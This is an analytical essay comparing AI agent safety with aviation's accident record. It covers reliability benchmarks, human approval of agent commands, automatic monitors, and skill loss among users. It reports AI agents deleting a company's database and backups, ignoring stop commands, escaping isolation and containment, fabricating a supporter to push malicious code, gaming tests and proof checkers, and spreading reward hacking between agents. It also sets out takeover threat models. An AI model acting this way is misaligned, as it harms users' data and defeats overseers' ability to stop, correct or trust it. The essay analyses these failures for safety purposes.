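AI agents show some of the same patterns. They fail test tasks less often than they did two years ago, and people who approve their actions one by one miss most of the dangerous commands that researchers plant. Evidence on whether AI erodes its users' skills is mixed. We can't tell whether agents have become less likely to cause accidents, because there is no accident rate for them comparable to aviation's.

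### The missing accident rate

There is no consistent count of the harm agents cause, and no consistent measure of exposure. The main public incident lists, the AI Incident Database and the similar AIAAIC, collect published reports of AI systems that caused harm or controversy. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found 695 incidents in these lists that involved people interacting with agents. The paper's definition of an agent includes chatbots and voice assistants, and the incidents vary widely in severity. A phone notification that announced the winner of a darts final before it was played counts as one incident, as does the deletion of a company's database.

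The lists also miss many incidents. The researchers compared incidents with "agent" in the title, 20 from one list and 16 from the other, and found only six in both. If each list were a random sample of incidents, there would be about 53 in total (20 × 16 ÷ 6), and the two lists together contain 30. The true number is probably higher, because dramatic incidents tend to appear on both lists and failures that companies fix quietly appear on neither. Wang and colleagues therefore don't use their counts to estimate how common any failure is.

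Exposure is just as hard to measure. An analyst could divide incidents by tasks, hours or individual actions and get different trends. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a novice's instruction typically leads to about five actions and an expert's to about 12. If novices' and experts' instructions caused harm equally often, the rate of harm per action would be less than half as high for experts. Developers can count their own agents' actions, but no one appears to have published a series that divides a consistent count of harm by a consistent measure of use.

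### Fewer failures in tests

Benchmark tests are the closest substitute, since researchers know how many tasks each agent attempted. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Each agent made five attempts at each of 26 airline customer-service tasks, such as refunds and booking changes, and 165 research tasks that involved browsing the web and handling files.

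Two agents with the same average success can fail in very different ways. The researchers borrowed four other measures from aviation, nuclear power and similar fields:

| Property | What it covers | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts turn out the same | Compared results, steps and costs across the five attempts |
| Robustness | Whether performance survives faults and small changes | Made tools fail, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
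| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | Asked for a confidence score after each task |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | Had another AI model look for violations and rate them |

If an agent succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts at a task, its consistency score for that task is (2p − 1)². Over five attempts, all successes or all failures score 1, while three successes score only 0.04. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest is perfectly consistent. One that solves every task three times out of five has the same average success rate but is much harder to manage, because its users can't learn which tasks not to give it.

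Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives the scores, averaged over both sets of tasks. These are the least and most accurate of the 15 agents:

| | Least accurate | Most accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks failed | 83% | 20% |
| Tasks with a rule violation | 33% | 1% |
| Consistency of results | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Discrimination (0.5 is chance) | 0.57 | 0.54 |

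On the customer-service tasks, Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, broke at least one rule in 64% of cases and succeeded in 20.5%, according to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku*. The newest models break rules far less often, and their most common violation is charging or refunding the wrong amount.

Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration, which is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its overall success rate, improved noticeably in recent models. They also measured discrimination, or whether an agent is more confident on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. Discrimination improved on the customer-service tasks but not on the research tasks, where some of the newest models got worse.

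Some of the gain in calibration may come from accuracy alone. An agent that always claimed 90% confidence would score 0.27 for calibration if it succeeded on 17% of tasks and 0.90 if it succeeded on 80%, without getting any better at recognising its mistakes. Some agents do tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, with discrimination scores of up to 0.75. But the most accurate agent scores barely above chance, so its confidence does little to help users decide which answers to check.

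Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability brought only small improvements in reliability. This conclusion depends partly on how they combine the scores. The least accurate agent fails five tasks in six, yet its overall reliability score, which leaves out safety, is 0.69. The score is that high because consistent failure counts as consistency and because most agents already handled faulty tools well. For many users, the drop in failures and rule violations will matter more than the overall score.

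The researchers also answer the objection that a capable enough model will be reliable anyway. They agree that a model that never fails is perfectly consistent, but point out that current models are far from that on realistic tasks.

In Princeton's latest round of tests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on the research tasks. While checking the tests, Princeton also found many cases in which an agent had gone straight to an online copy of the answers, so it blocked access to the main copies. The tests don't yet cover newer models such as Claude Opus 5.

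### Surprises and deleted data

Wang and colleagues sorted their incidents into 12 kinds of failure. They also separated 453 incidents in which the user was involved at each step from 242 in which the agent took the lead.

The category closest to automation surprise is "boundary violation", in which an agent does more than the user thought they had delegated. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Boundary violations appeared in 38% of incidents where the agent took the lead and 38% of the others. In 22% of the incidents where the agent took the lead, the failure was visible but nobody had a real chance to stop it, compared with 1% of the others.

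This gap is unsurprising, since a user involved at every step can usually object. Journalists' choices and the later dates of most high-autonomy incidents could also affect the gap. All 12 kinds of failure appeared in both groups, so greater autonomy seems to have changed the form of failures more than it created new kinds.

The deletion of PocketOS's data in 2026 shows how little time people can have to step in. An agent in the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's test environment. It used an access token issued for managing internet domains that also allowed it to delete live data. In about nine seconds, the agent deleted the company's main database and every backup stored at the same level.

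No supervisor could have taken over in nine seconds. The backups were supposed to be a second layer of protection, but the same token could delete both the data and its backups, which made this a common-cause failure. A token limited to managing domains would have prevented the loss however badly the agent behaved. The agent later wrote, "I violated every principle I was given", but that is weak evidence of what went wrong, because agents can give misleading accounts of their own actions.

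Having more time to intervene doesn't always help. An alignment director at Meta watched an agent called OpenClaw delete emails from her inbox and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop. It kept going, and had deleted more than 200 emails by the time she reached her computer and ended the process. Her stop commands went through the agent itself, a weakness that process plants avoid by keeping the shutdown system separate from the controls.

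### Do users stop checking?

By default, Claude Code used to ask for permission before each action, though users could turn the requests off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (each running from the user's instruction until the agent stops), compared with 5% for new users.

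Anthropic thinks this is a change in how people supervise rather than neglect. New users approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the figures don't prove it. Someone who approves every step can reject a bad one without interrupting, so part of the shift to interruptions follows simply from no longer approving each step. Turns without approvals may also contain more work, which leaves more to interrupt. Interruptions also don't show how much users missed. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

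Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a better test. While 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, researchers replaced one permission request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic AI classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

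Adding the testers to the classifier would have helped very little. They rejected only six of the 116 commands the classifier allowed, which would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the two had failed independently, we would expect the testers to catch about 16, but both apparently classed some of the same commands as harmless.

Anthropic was about to make the automatic check its default, so it had an interest in this result. The testers also worked in a test environment, and people may take more care with their own code. Still, real users approve 97% of requests. Most requests are harmless, so that figure alone is weak evidence that users approve carelessly. The same users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they evidently don't approve everything without reading it.

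Supervision could therefore work better with less step-by-step approval. People can concentrate on the plan and the finished work while software checks each command. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for. These rates apply only to flagged sessions, and people who choose different settings may also give the agent different tasks.

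The automatic check can also hand decisions back to the user at a bad time. After it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. By then, the agent has repeatedly tried something risky, and the user may not have been following its work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

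### Do doctors and programmers lose skill?

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, where AI software marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. The software only gives warnings, so it isn't an agent. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence that clinicians' unaided performance fell after they started using AI. In that 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after.

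The share of these unassisted colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the study had no comparison group, and the patients may have differed between the two periods.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such decline among 13 Norwegian doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after using AI. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

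| | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change from before to after in either group.

Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may have had little to lose, because the AI hadn't improved their detection and they may not have relied on it. The Norwegian results are also compatible with a fall of about five percentage points.

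Studies of programming mostly test whether people learn less with AI, not whether they lose skills they already have. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which professional software engineers learned an unfamiliar code library. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz and didn't finish significantly faster.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who used AI with 26 who didn't. Right after the session, 48% of the AI group could accurately recall a line of their code, compared with 85% of the others. But students have less reason to remember a line they didn't write. On one task, the group without AI worked almost twice as long, which may itself have helped them remember more.

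*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also reports a trial with the opposite result. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 participants supervised tests and found that access to an AI assistant while learning raised their later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain lasted a week. Participants who asked the assistant to explain concepts gained most, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had access to it. Shen and Tamkin found a similar difference among their engineers. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the more motivated learners may simply have asked for more explanations.

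*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest site, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records showed stronger signs of AI use generally improved more slowly, but those on the rosters of elite contests did not. That again suggests the effect depends on how people use AI, though the study inferred AI use from practice records.

### Does using agents weaken the people who oversee them?

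*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) combines these concerns into one argument. Users have to do their own work while checking an agent's actions, which arrive faster than they can read them. Repeated approval requests wear down their attention, so they approve without thinking. Like the operators Bainbridge described, they also lose practice and lose track of the work, so they are less able to judge the agent's actions. Because developers train models on human feedback, careless approvals could also teach future agents the wrong behavior.

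The planted-command experiment strongly supports the claim about attention, at least within a single session. The evidence for the claim about skill is weaker. People who hand a task to AI often learn less from it, but the evidence that experts lose skill comes mostly from the Polish study.

Losing expertise would probably matter. Anthropic found that when Claude Code sessions ran into trouble, expert users reached a verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%. An AI model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, which may exaggerate the link. The study defined expertise as understanding the problem rather than being able to write code. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Losing the ability to code by hand may therefore matter less than losing a grasp of what the code should do.

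No study seems to have tested the full argument that months of using agents make a person worse at catching the agents' mistakes. Researchers could test it by planting errors in the agents' work at the start and again six months later, and comparing heavy users with light ones. Experienced users interrupt agents more often, which is some evidence against the argument but too ambiguous to settle it.

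Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add deliberate pauses at important moments, and employers to rotate reviewers and help them keep their skills. These measures are compatible with automatic checks on routine commands, as long as people still review the few actions that matter most. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, Anthropic judged only 0.8% to be irreversible. A typical Claude Code session has about 40 actions, so at that rate a user would face an irreversible one about every third session. A user could review that few carefully, if the software can reliably pick them out.

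## Where does the comparison with AI agents break down?

The comparison is weakest when an agent pursues a goal nobody wanted, because no autopilot has looked for a way around its safeguards. Agents also do more varied work than autopilots, developers replace them much more often, and their use can grow faster than air traffic did. Some differences favour agents, since people can undo many of the agents' mistakes and other agents can help catch them.

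### Open-ended tasks and trained behaviour

Engineers can write down what an autopilot should do in each of its modes, but nobody can list in advance the situations a general-purpose agent will meet, because the same agent may book a flight and then edit a database. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) points out that traditional hazard analysis worked well for systems that behave predictably, don't learn, and have explicitly programmed goals. AI systems may violate many of these conditions.

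A company can limit what an agent can access even if it can't predict what the agent will try. A narrower access token would have done this at PocketOS. But people want agents largely because they can do many things, so companies will face constant pressure to widen agents' permissions.

Even a fixed function can become dangerous in a new setting. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), Boeing argued to regulators that MCAS had worked well in a military tanker, but the 737 MAX version had important differences. Developers put the same AI model into many products, and a good record in one may not carry over to another.

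Agents also differ from autopilots in how they acquire their behaviour. Engineers specified what MCAS would do, and investigators could explain its part in both crashes once they knew the rule. An AI model's behaviour instead comes from training, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Che and Wu (2026) found in *Greed Is Learned* that this can teach a model to chase a payoff it can see, such as a balance or a score, at the expense of its real task. The model did this even in subject areas outside its training.

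Like AI agents, pilots learn their behaviour through training. Aviation tests them regularly and gives them a colleague who checks their work, and it has never needed a full account of what happens in a pilot's brain. But a test is useful only if the person or machine behaves in roughly the same way afterwards. Paul Christiano, who used to lead research at OpenAI on making AI pursue the goals people intend, says AI systems can notice that they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Pilots may also fly more carefully in front of an examiner, but an autopilot can't recognise a certification test.

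### Fast releases and weak reporting

Airliners stay in service for decades, while an AI model may be out of date within a year. By the time researchers have a reliable failure rate for a model, most of its users may have moved to another one. Regulators must also approve an airliner before it carries passengers, whereas AI developers mostly decide for themselves when a model is ready. A former safety lead at OpenAI wants releases to involve "careful, time-consuming planning" (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*).

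Certification does not guarantee safety, though, as the 737 MAX showed, and developers who can release software quickly can also repair it quickly. Developers also sometimes slow down. TechSpot (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested safeguards. Legal duties are also emerging, and OpenAI has published a document explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. These duties are still much lighter than the approval process for an airliner.

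Incident reporting is also weaker for AI agents. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, calls for common reporting protocols, which suggests that good ones don't yet exist. After OpenAI disclosed a security breach by its own agents, other major developers made similar disclosures, according to CPO Magazine. Some of them had probably known about incidents that they hadn't published. Reported incidents could therefore rise because companies have become more open, even if their agents have become safer.

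The aviation industry also had to learn to share reports of near misses, such as those before the Strasbourg crash. Agents are easier to monitor in one respect, because software can record every command they issue. Information about agents is missing mostly because those who have it don't share it, which companies and governments can change.

### Stopping and recovering

No single safe state works for all agents. A coding agent can usually stop as safely as a train, but stopping halfway through moving a database may leave the database unusable. An agent that runs a chemical plant would have to deal with the plant's dangers, including those of an abrupt shutdown.

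The stopping mechanism also has to work. OpenAI halts the process if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a safety alert is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. This resembles a railway's fail-safe design, although a train would brake at once. In September 2026, a research model got out of its restricted training environment and the kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

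OpenAI can now stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. That would limit the damage from an agent that misbehaves for hours, but the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. Only permissions and separate backups protect against a single destructive command.

Backups also make many agents' mistakes less harmful than a pilot's, because a company can use them to recover deleted files.

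Agents may also do the recovery work that Bainbridge expected to fall to people. A monitoring agent doesn't get bored, and its developer can have it practise on thousands of simulated failures that a human operator might never see. In the Claude Code experiment, the automatic check already caught far more of the planted commands than people did. This is probably the best reason to think aviation's record is too pessimistic a guide to agents. The main concern is that an agent and its monitor may make the same mistakes, especially if both run on the same model.

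### Agents that pursue an unwanted aim

Safety engineers usually assume that each safeguard fails occasionally and more or less at random. A system that looks for a way past a safeguard can try many times, which makes it more likely to get through. Suppose a safeguard stops 99 out of 100 different attempts. A single attempt has a 1% chance of success, but the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

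Once pilots cut the power to the stabiliser's motor, MCAS had no other way to push the nose down, whereas AI agents sometimes find another way when one is blocked. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that during the company's own security tests, with safeguards reduced, agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and into another company's systems, which nobody had told them to target.

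People have deliberately crashed aircraft, as the Germanwings co-pilot did in 2015. Airbus excludes deliberate acts from its accident rates, so those rates leave out the closest human equivalent of a misaligned AI agent.

Christiano thinks this kind of failure could end human control. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *‘Sock puppets’*). By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run the world, and a person could no more stop them than stop the US military. He put the risk over three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). In an interview with Patel, he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1% (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

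His reasoning starts with training, which rewards a model for scoring well rather than for helping people. More capable models are also better at gaming the scoring. He gives the example of a British government safety evaluation in which a Claude agent posted malicious code to a public project. When the project's human maintainers got in its way, it invented a supporter to persuade them that the code was acceptable.

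Christiano also thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, developers will build superintelligence within a year. People would then have little chance of controlling a system that had learned the wrong goal. Developers might want to slow down, but he thinks their security is too weak to stop someone from stealing the technology and carrying on. He doubts that any single current method has more than a 50% chance of keeping such a system under control.

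These numbers are Christiano's judgement and could not be calculated from past failures. He is also now on the board of OpenAI's foundation. But Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he had long expected AI to develop gradually and safely. His change of mind is therefore harder to dismiss than a warning from someone who had always predicted disaster.

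Kroll and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, rejecting the idea that AI is an alien technology for which engineers must reinvent safety. They argue that people often knew about the hazards before disasters such as Three Mile Island and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, but organisational, political and economic pressures kept them from acting. They expect AI to fail in similar ways, and think that worrying about hypothetical future systems distracts from these failures.

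Much of the accident record supports them. Airbus knew about blocked Pitot tubes before Air France 447 crashed, and Washington's Metro nearly had a similar collision four years before the one at Fort Totten. They also describe a wrong goal in much simpler software, a healthcare model that used the cost of patients' care to measure how ill they were. Less was spent on Black patients in the United States for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs.

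But the fact that organisations ignore hazards doesn't rule out agents creating new ones. A company in a hurry is also more likely to release an agent with an unwanted aim. The bigger disagreement is over whether people could learn from a serious failure. Aviation became safe partly because investigators could study each crash and airlines could fix the cause. A takeover of the kind Christiano describes would leave nobody able to do that.

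### Will AI failures look like industrial accidents?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure whether AI models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times. If it chose the same wrong answer every time, its error was consistent, which statisticians call bias. If it switched between answers, its error was inconsistent, which they call variance. The two parts add up to the total:

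error = bias² + variance

The researchers' main measure, "error-incoherence", is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if a model's errors are perfectly consistent and 1 if they are entirely inconsistent.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks, and questions about AI safety. Errors became more inconsistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Even on the same question, errors were more inconsistent in longer attempts than in shorter ones, although both were about equally accurate.

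The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate test, the researchers trained small models to imitate a step-by-step mathematical search. The larger ones made less error overall, but a larger share of their remaining error was inconsistent. Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AI will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable behaviour, but is less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal.

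If they are right, the comparison with aviation becomes stronger, because engineers have good defences against inconsistent errors, such as repeating a calculation or taking a vote among several units. Averaging o4-mini's answers to a question reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers averaged. Averaging doesn't help with an action that an agent can take only once, such as sending a payment.

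However, error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, and it can mislead in the same way as automation's share of accidents. Suppose a model's error consists of 50 units of bias and 50 of variance, and a better model cuts these to 1 and 9. Error-incoherence rises from 50% to 90%, although both kinds of error have fallen. It can also stay high when the remaining consistent errors do the most harm.

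*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the related objection that a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent, while a dangerous model could count as incoherent. The post adds that larger models were no less consistent than smaller ones in most experiments, and that a model hiding its aims would look harmless in tests like these. In a reply, a member of the research team agreed that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for AI safety.

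*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the result on longer reasoning, because a long argument may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one. The pattern would then come from the questions rather than the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that "incoherence" combines failures with different causes and remedies. Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on the hot mess paper, defends the general approach. He expects measured trends in errors to predict the behaviour of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do.

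The study also contradicts Christiano less than it seems to. Its tasks had clear right answers, and the researchers don't think there was much of a gap between what training had rewarded and what people wanted. They worry that where such a gap exists, as in Christiano's argument, consistent errors would come to dominate as models improve. Hägele and colleagues also did the research in summer 2025, and developers have since replaced the models they tested with far more capable ones.

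### Cheating that spreads between agents

Redundancy works best when units fail independently. According to *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents that can see each other's work may not fail independently. The paper's 17 experiments used about 20,000 agents, mostly running GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests, so an honest agent had to fail the faulty test or report it.

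When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 94% of agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had passed then cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

A rough calculation suggests that this could make a dishonest majority about 14 times as likely in a voting system. Suppose three agents vote on a result, much as an aircraft computer compares readings from three sensors. If each agent cheats independently 7% of the time, at least two will cheat in about 1.4% of cases. Now suppose they share a record in which any cheat appears as accepted, and each of the others then cheats 94% of the time. At least one agent will start cheating in about 20% of cases, and a second will almost always follow, so at least two will also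 cheat in about 20% of cases.

Catching cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. With one cheater in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two warnings. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

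Cheating did not always spread, though. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. None of the 3,055 agents in the large networks cheated on their second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test.

Cheating has also spread without a planted cheater. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that in a Google DeepMind experiment, the system automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found fraudulent ones. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes bad behaviour that seems to have spread through a message board the agents used, but says the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

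When AI agents share a record, one agent's failure can cause another's. This differs from a software flaw shared by 6,000 A320s, where an incident on one jet doesn't make an incident on another more likely.

### When use grows faster than reliability

The total number of failures is the number of tasks multiplied by the failures per task. If failures per task halve while the number of tasks grows tenfold, total failures grow fivefold:

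0.5 × 10 = 5

If use grew tenfold, failures per task would have to fall by 90% to keep total failures constant. In Princeton's tests, the least accurate agent failed 83% of its tasks and the most accurate failed 20%. Even an improvement that large would leave 2.4 times as many failures as before. Users also tend to give better agents harder and more important work, so the average failure could do more harm.

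Airline flights grew roughly twentyfold between 1965 and 2025, so the accident rate had to fall by 95% just to keep the number of accidents constant. But that growth was only about 5% a year, or a doubling every 14 years. Investigators had time to study accidents, and airlines had time to replace their aircraft, before traffic doubled again. If the use of AI agents grew tenfold in two years, it would double about every seven months.

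### Can safety engineering carry over?

Barrett and colleagues apply System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to AI. An analyst identifies the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them, maps who or what controls each part of the system, lists the control actions that would be unsafe, and works out what could cause those actions. The method doesn't require any part to break, so it suits accidents in which every part worked as designed.

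For PocketOS, the loss was the company's data, and the dangerous condition was a single token that could delete the data and the backups. An analyst could have found this without knowing how the agent's model worked. STPA would also draw attention to a stop command that has to pass through the agent it is meant to stop. But Barrett and colleagues leave out the problem of giving AI the right goals, and they haven't yet covered systems with several agents or AI that improves itself. They consider it an open question whether the method would work for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

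OpenAI wants to borrow the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument about a system's risks, from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, September 2026) proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any of the most advanced reinforcement learning runs can continue. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as in those industries, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

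Writing down the argument would at least let other people challenge its assumptions. Someone outside Boeing might have asked, for example, what other alarms pilots would be hearing when MCAS activated by mistake. But a company can produce the document without becoming any safer, which Kroll and colleagues call "symbolic compliance".

Machine-checked proofs offer more certainty, but about a narrower range of claims. AI can now write a proof that a program has some property, and a separate checker verifies every step. If the checker is sound, it doesn't matter whether the AI that wrote the proof was careless or dishonest. But people still have to check that it proves the right statement. In the DeepMind experiment, an agent found that it could change the meaning of a theorem's symbols without changing its text, so the checker accepted a proof of something trivial.

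A proof could establish that a program never writes outside one folder, but nobody knows how to state "does what the user would want" precisely enough to prove it. Even a proof that MCAS met its specification would not have prevented either 737 MAX crash, because the specification let the system act on data from a single sensor.

### Too optimistic or too pessimistic?

Aviation's record probably understates the risk from agents that have broad permissions, build on each other's work, or might pursue aims of their own. Their failures are less independent than aircraft failures, and people may deploy many more of them before learning from the early accidents. The record probably overstates the risk from agents with narrow permissions and reversible tasks, because people can undo their mistakes and a second agent can monitor them without getting tired.

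Fast releases spread flaws as quickly as repairs, so the comparison could either overstate or understate the risk from AI agents. Weak reporting makes it harder to tell which. An agent can also move from the safer group to the more dangerous one as soon as someone gives it an access token with more permissions than its job requires.
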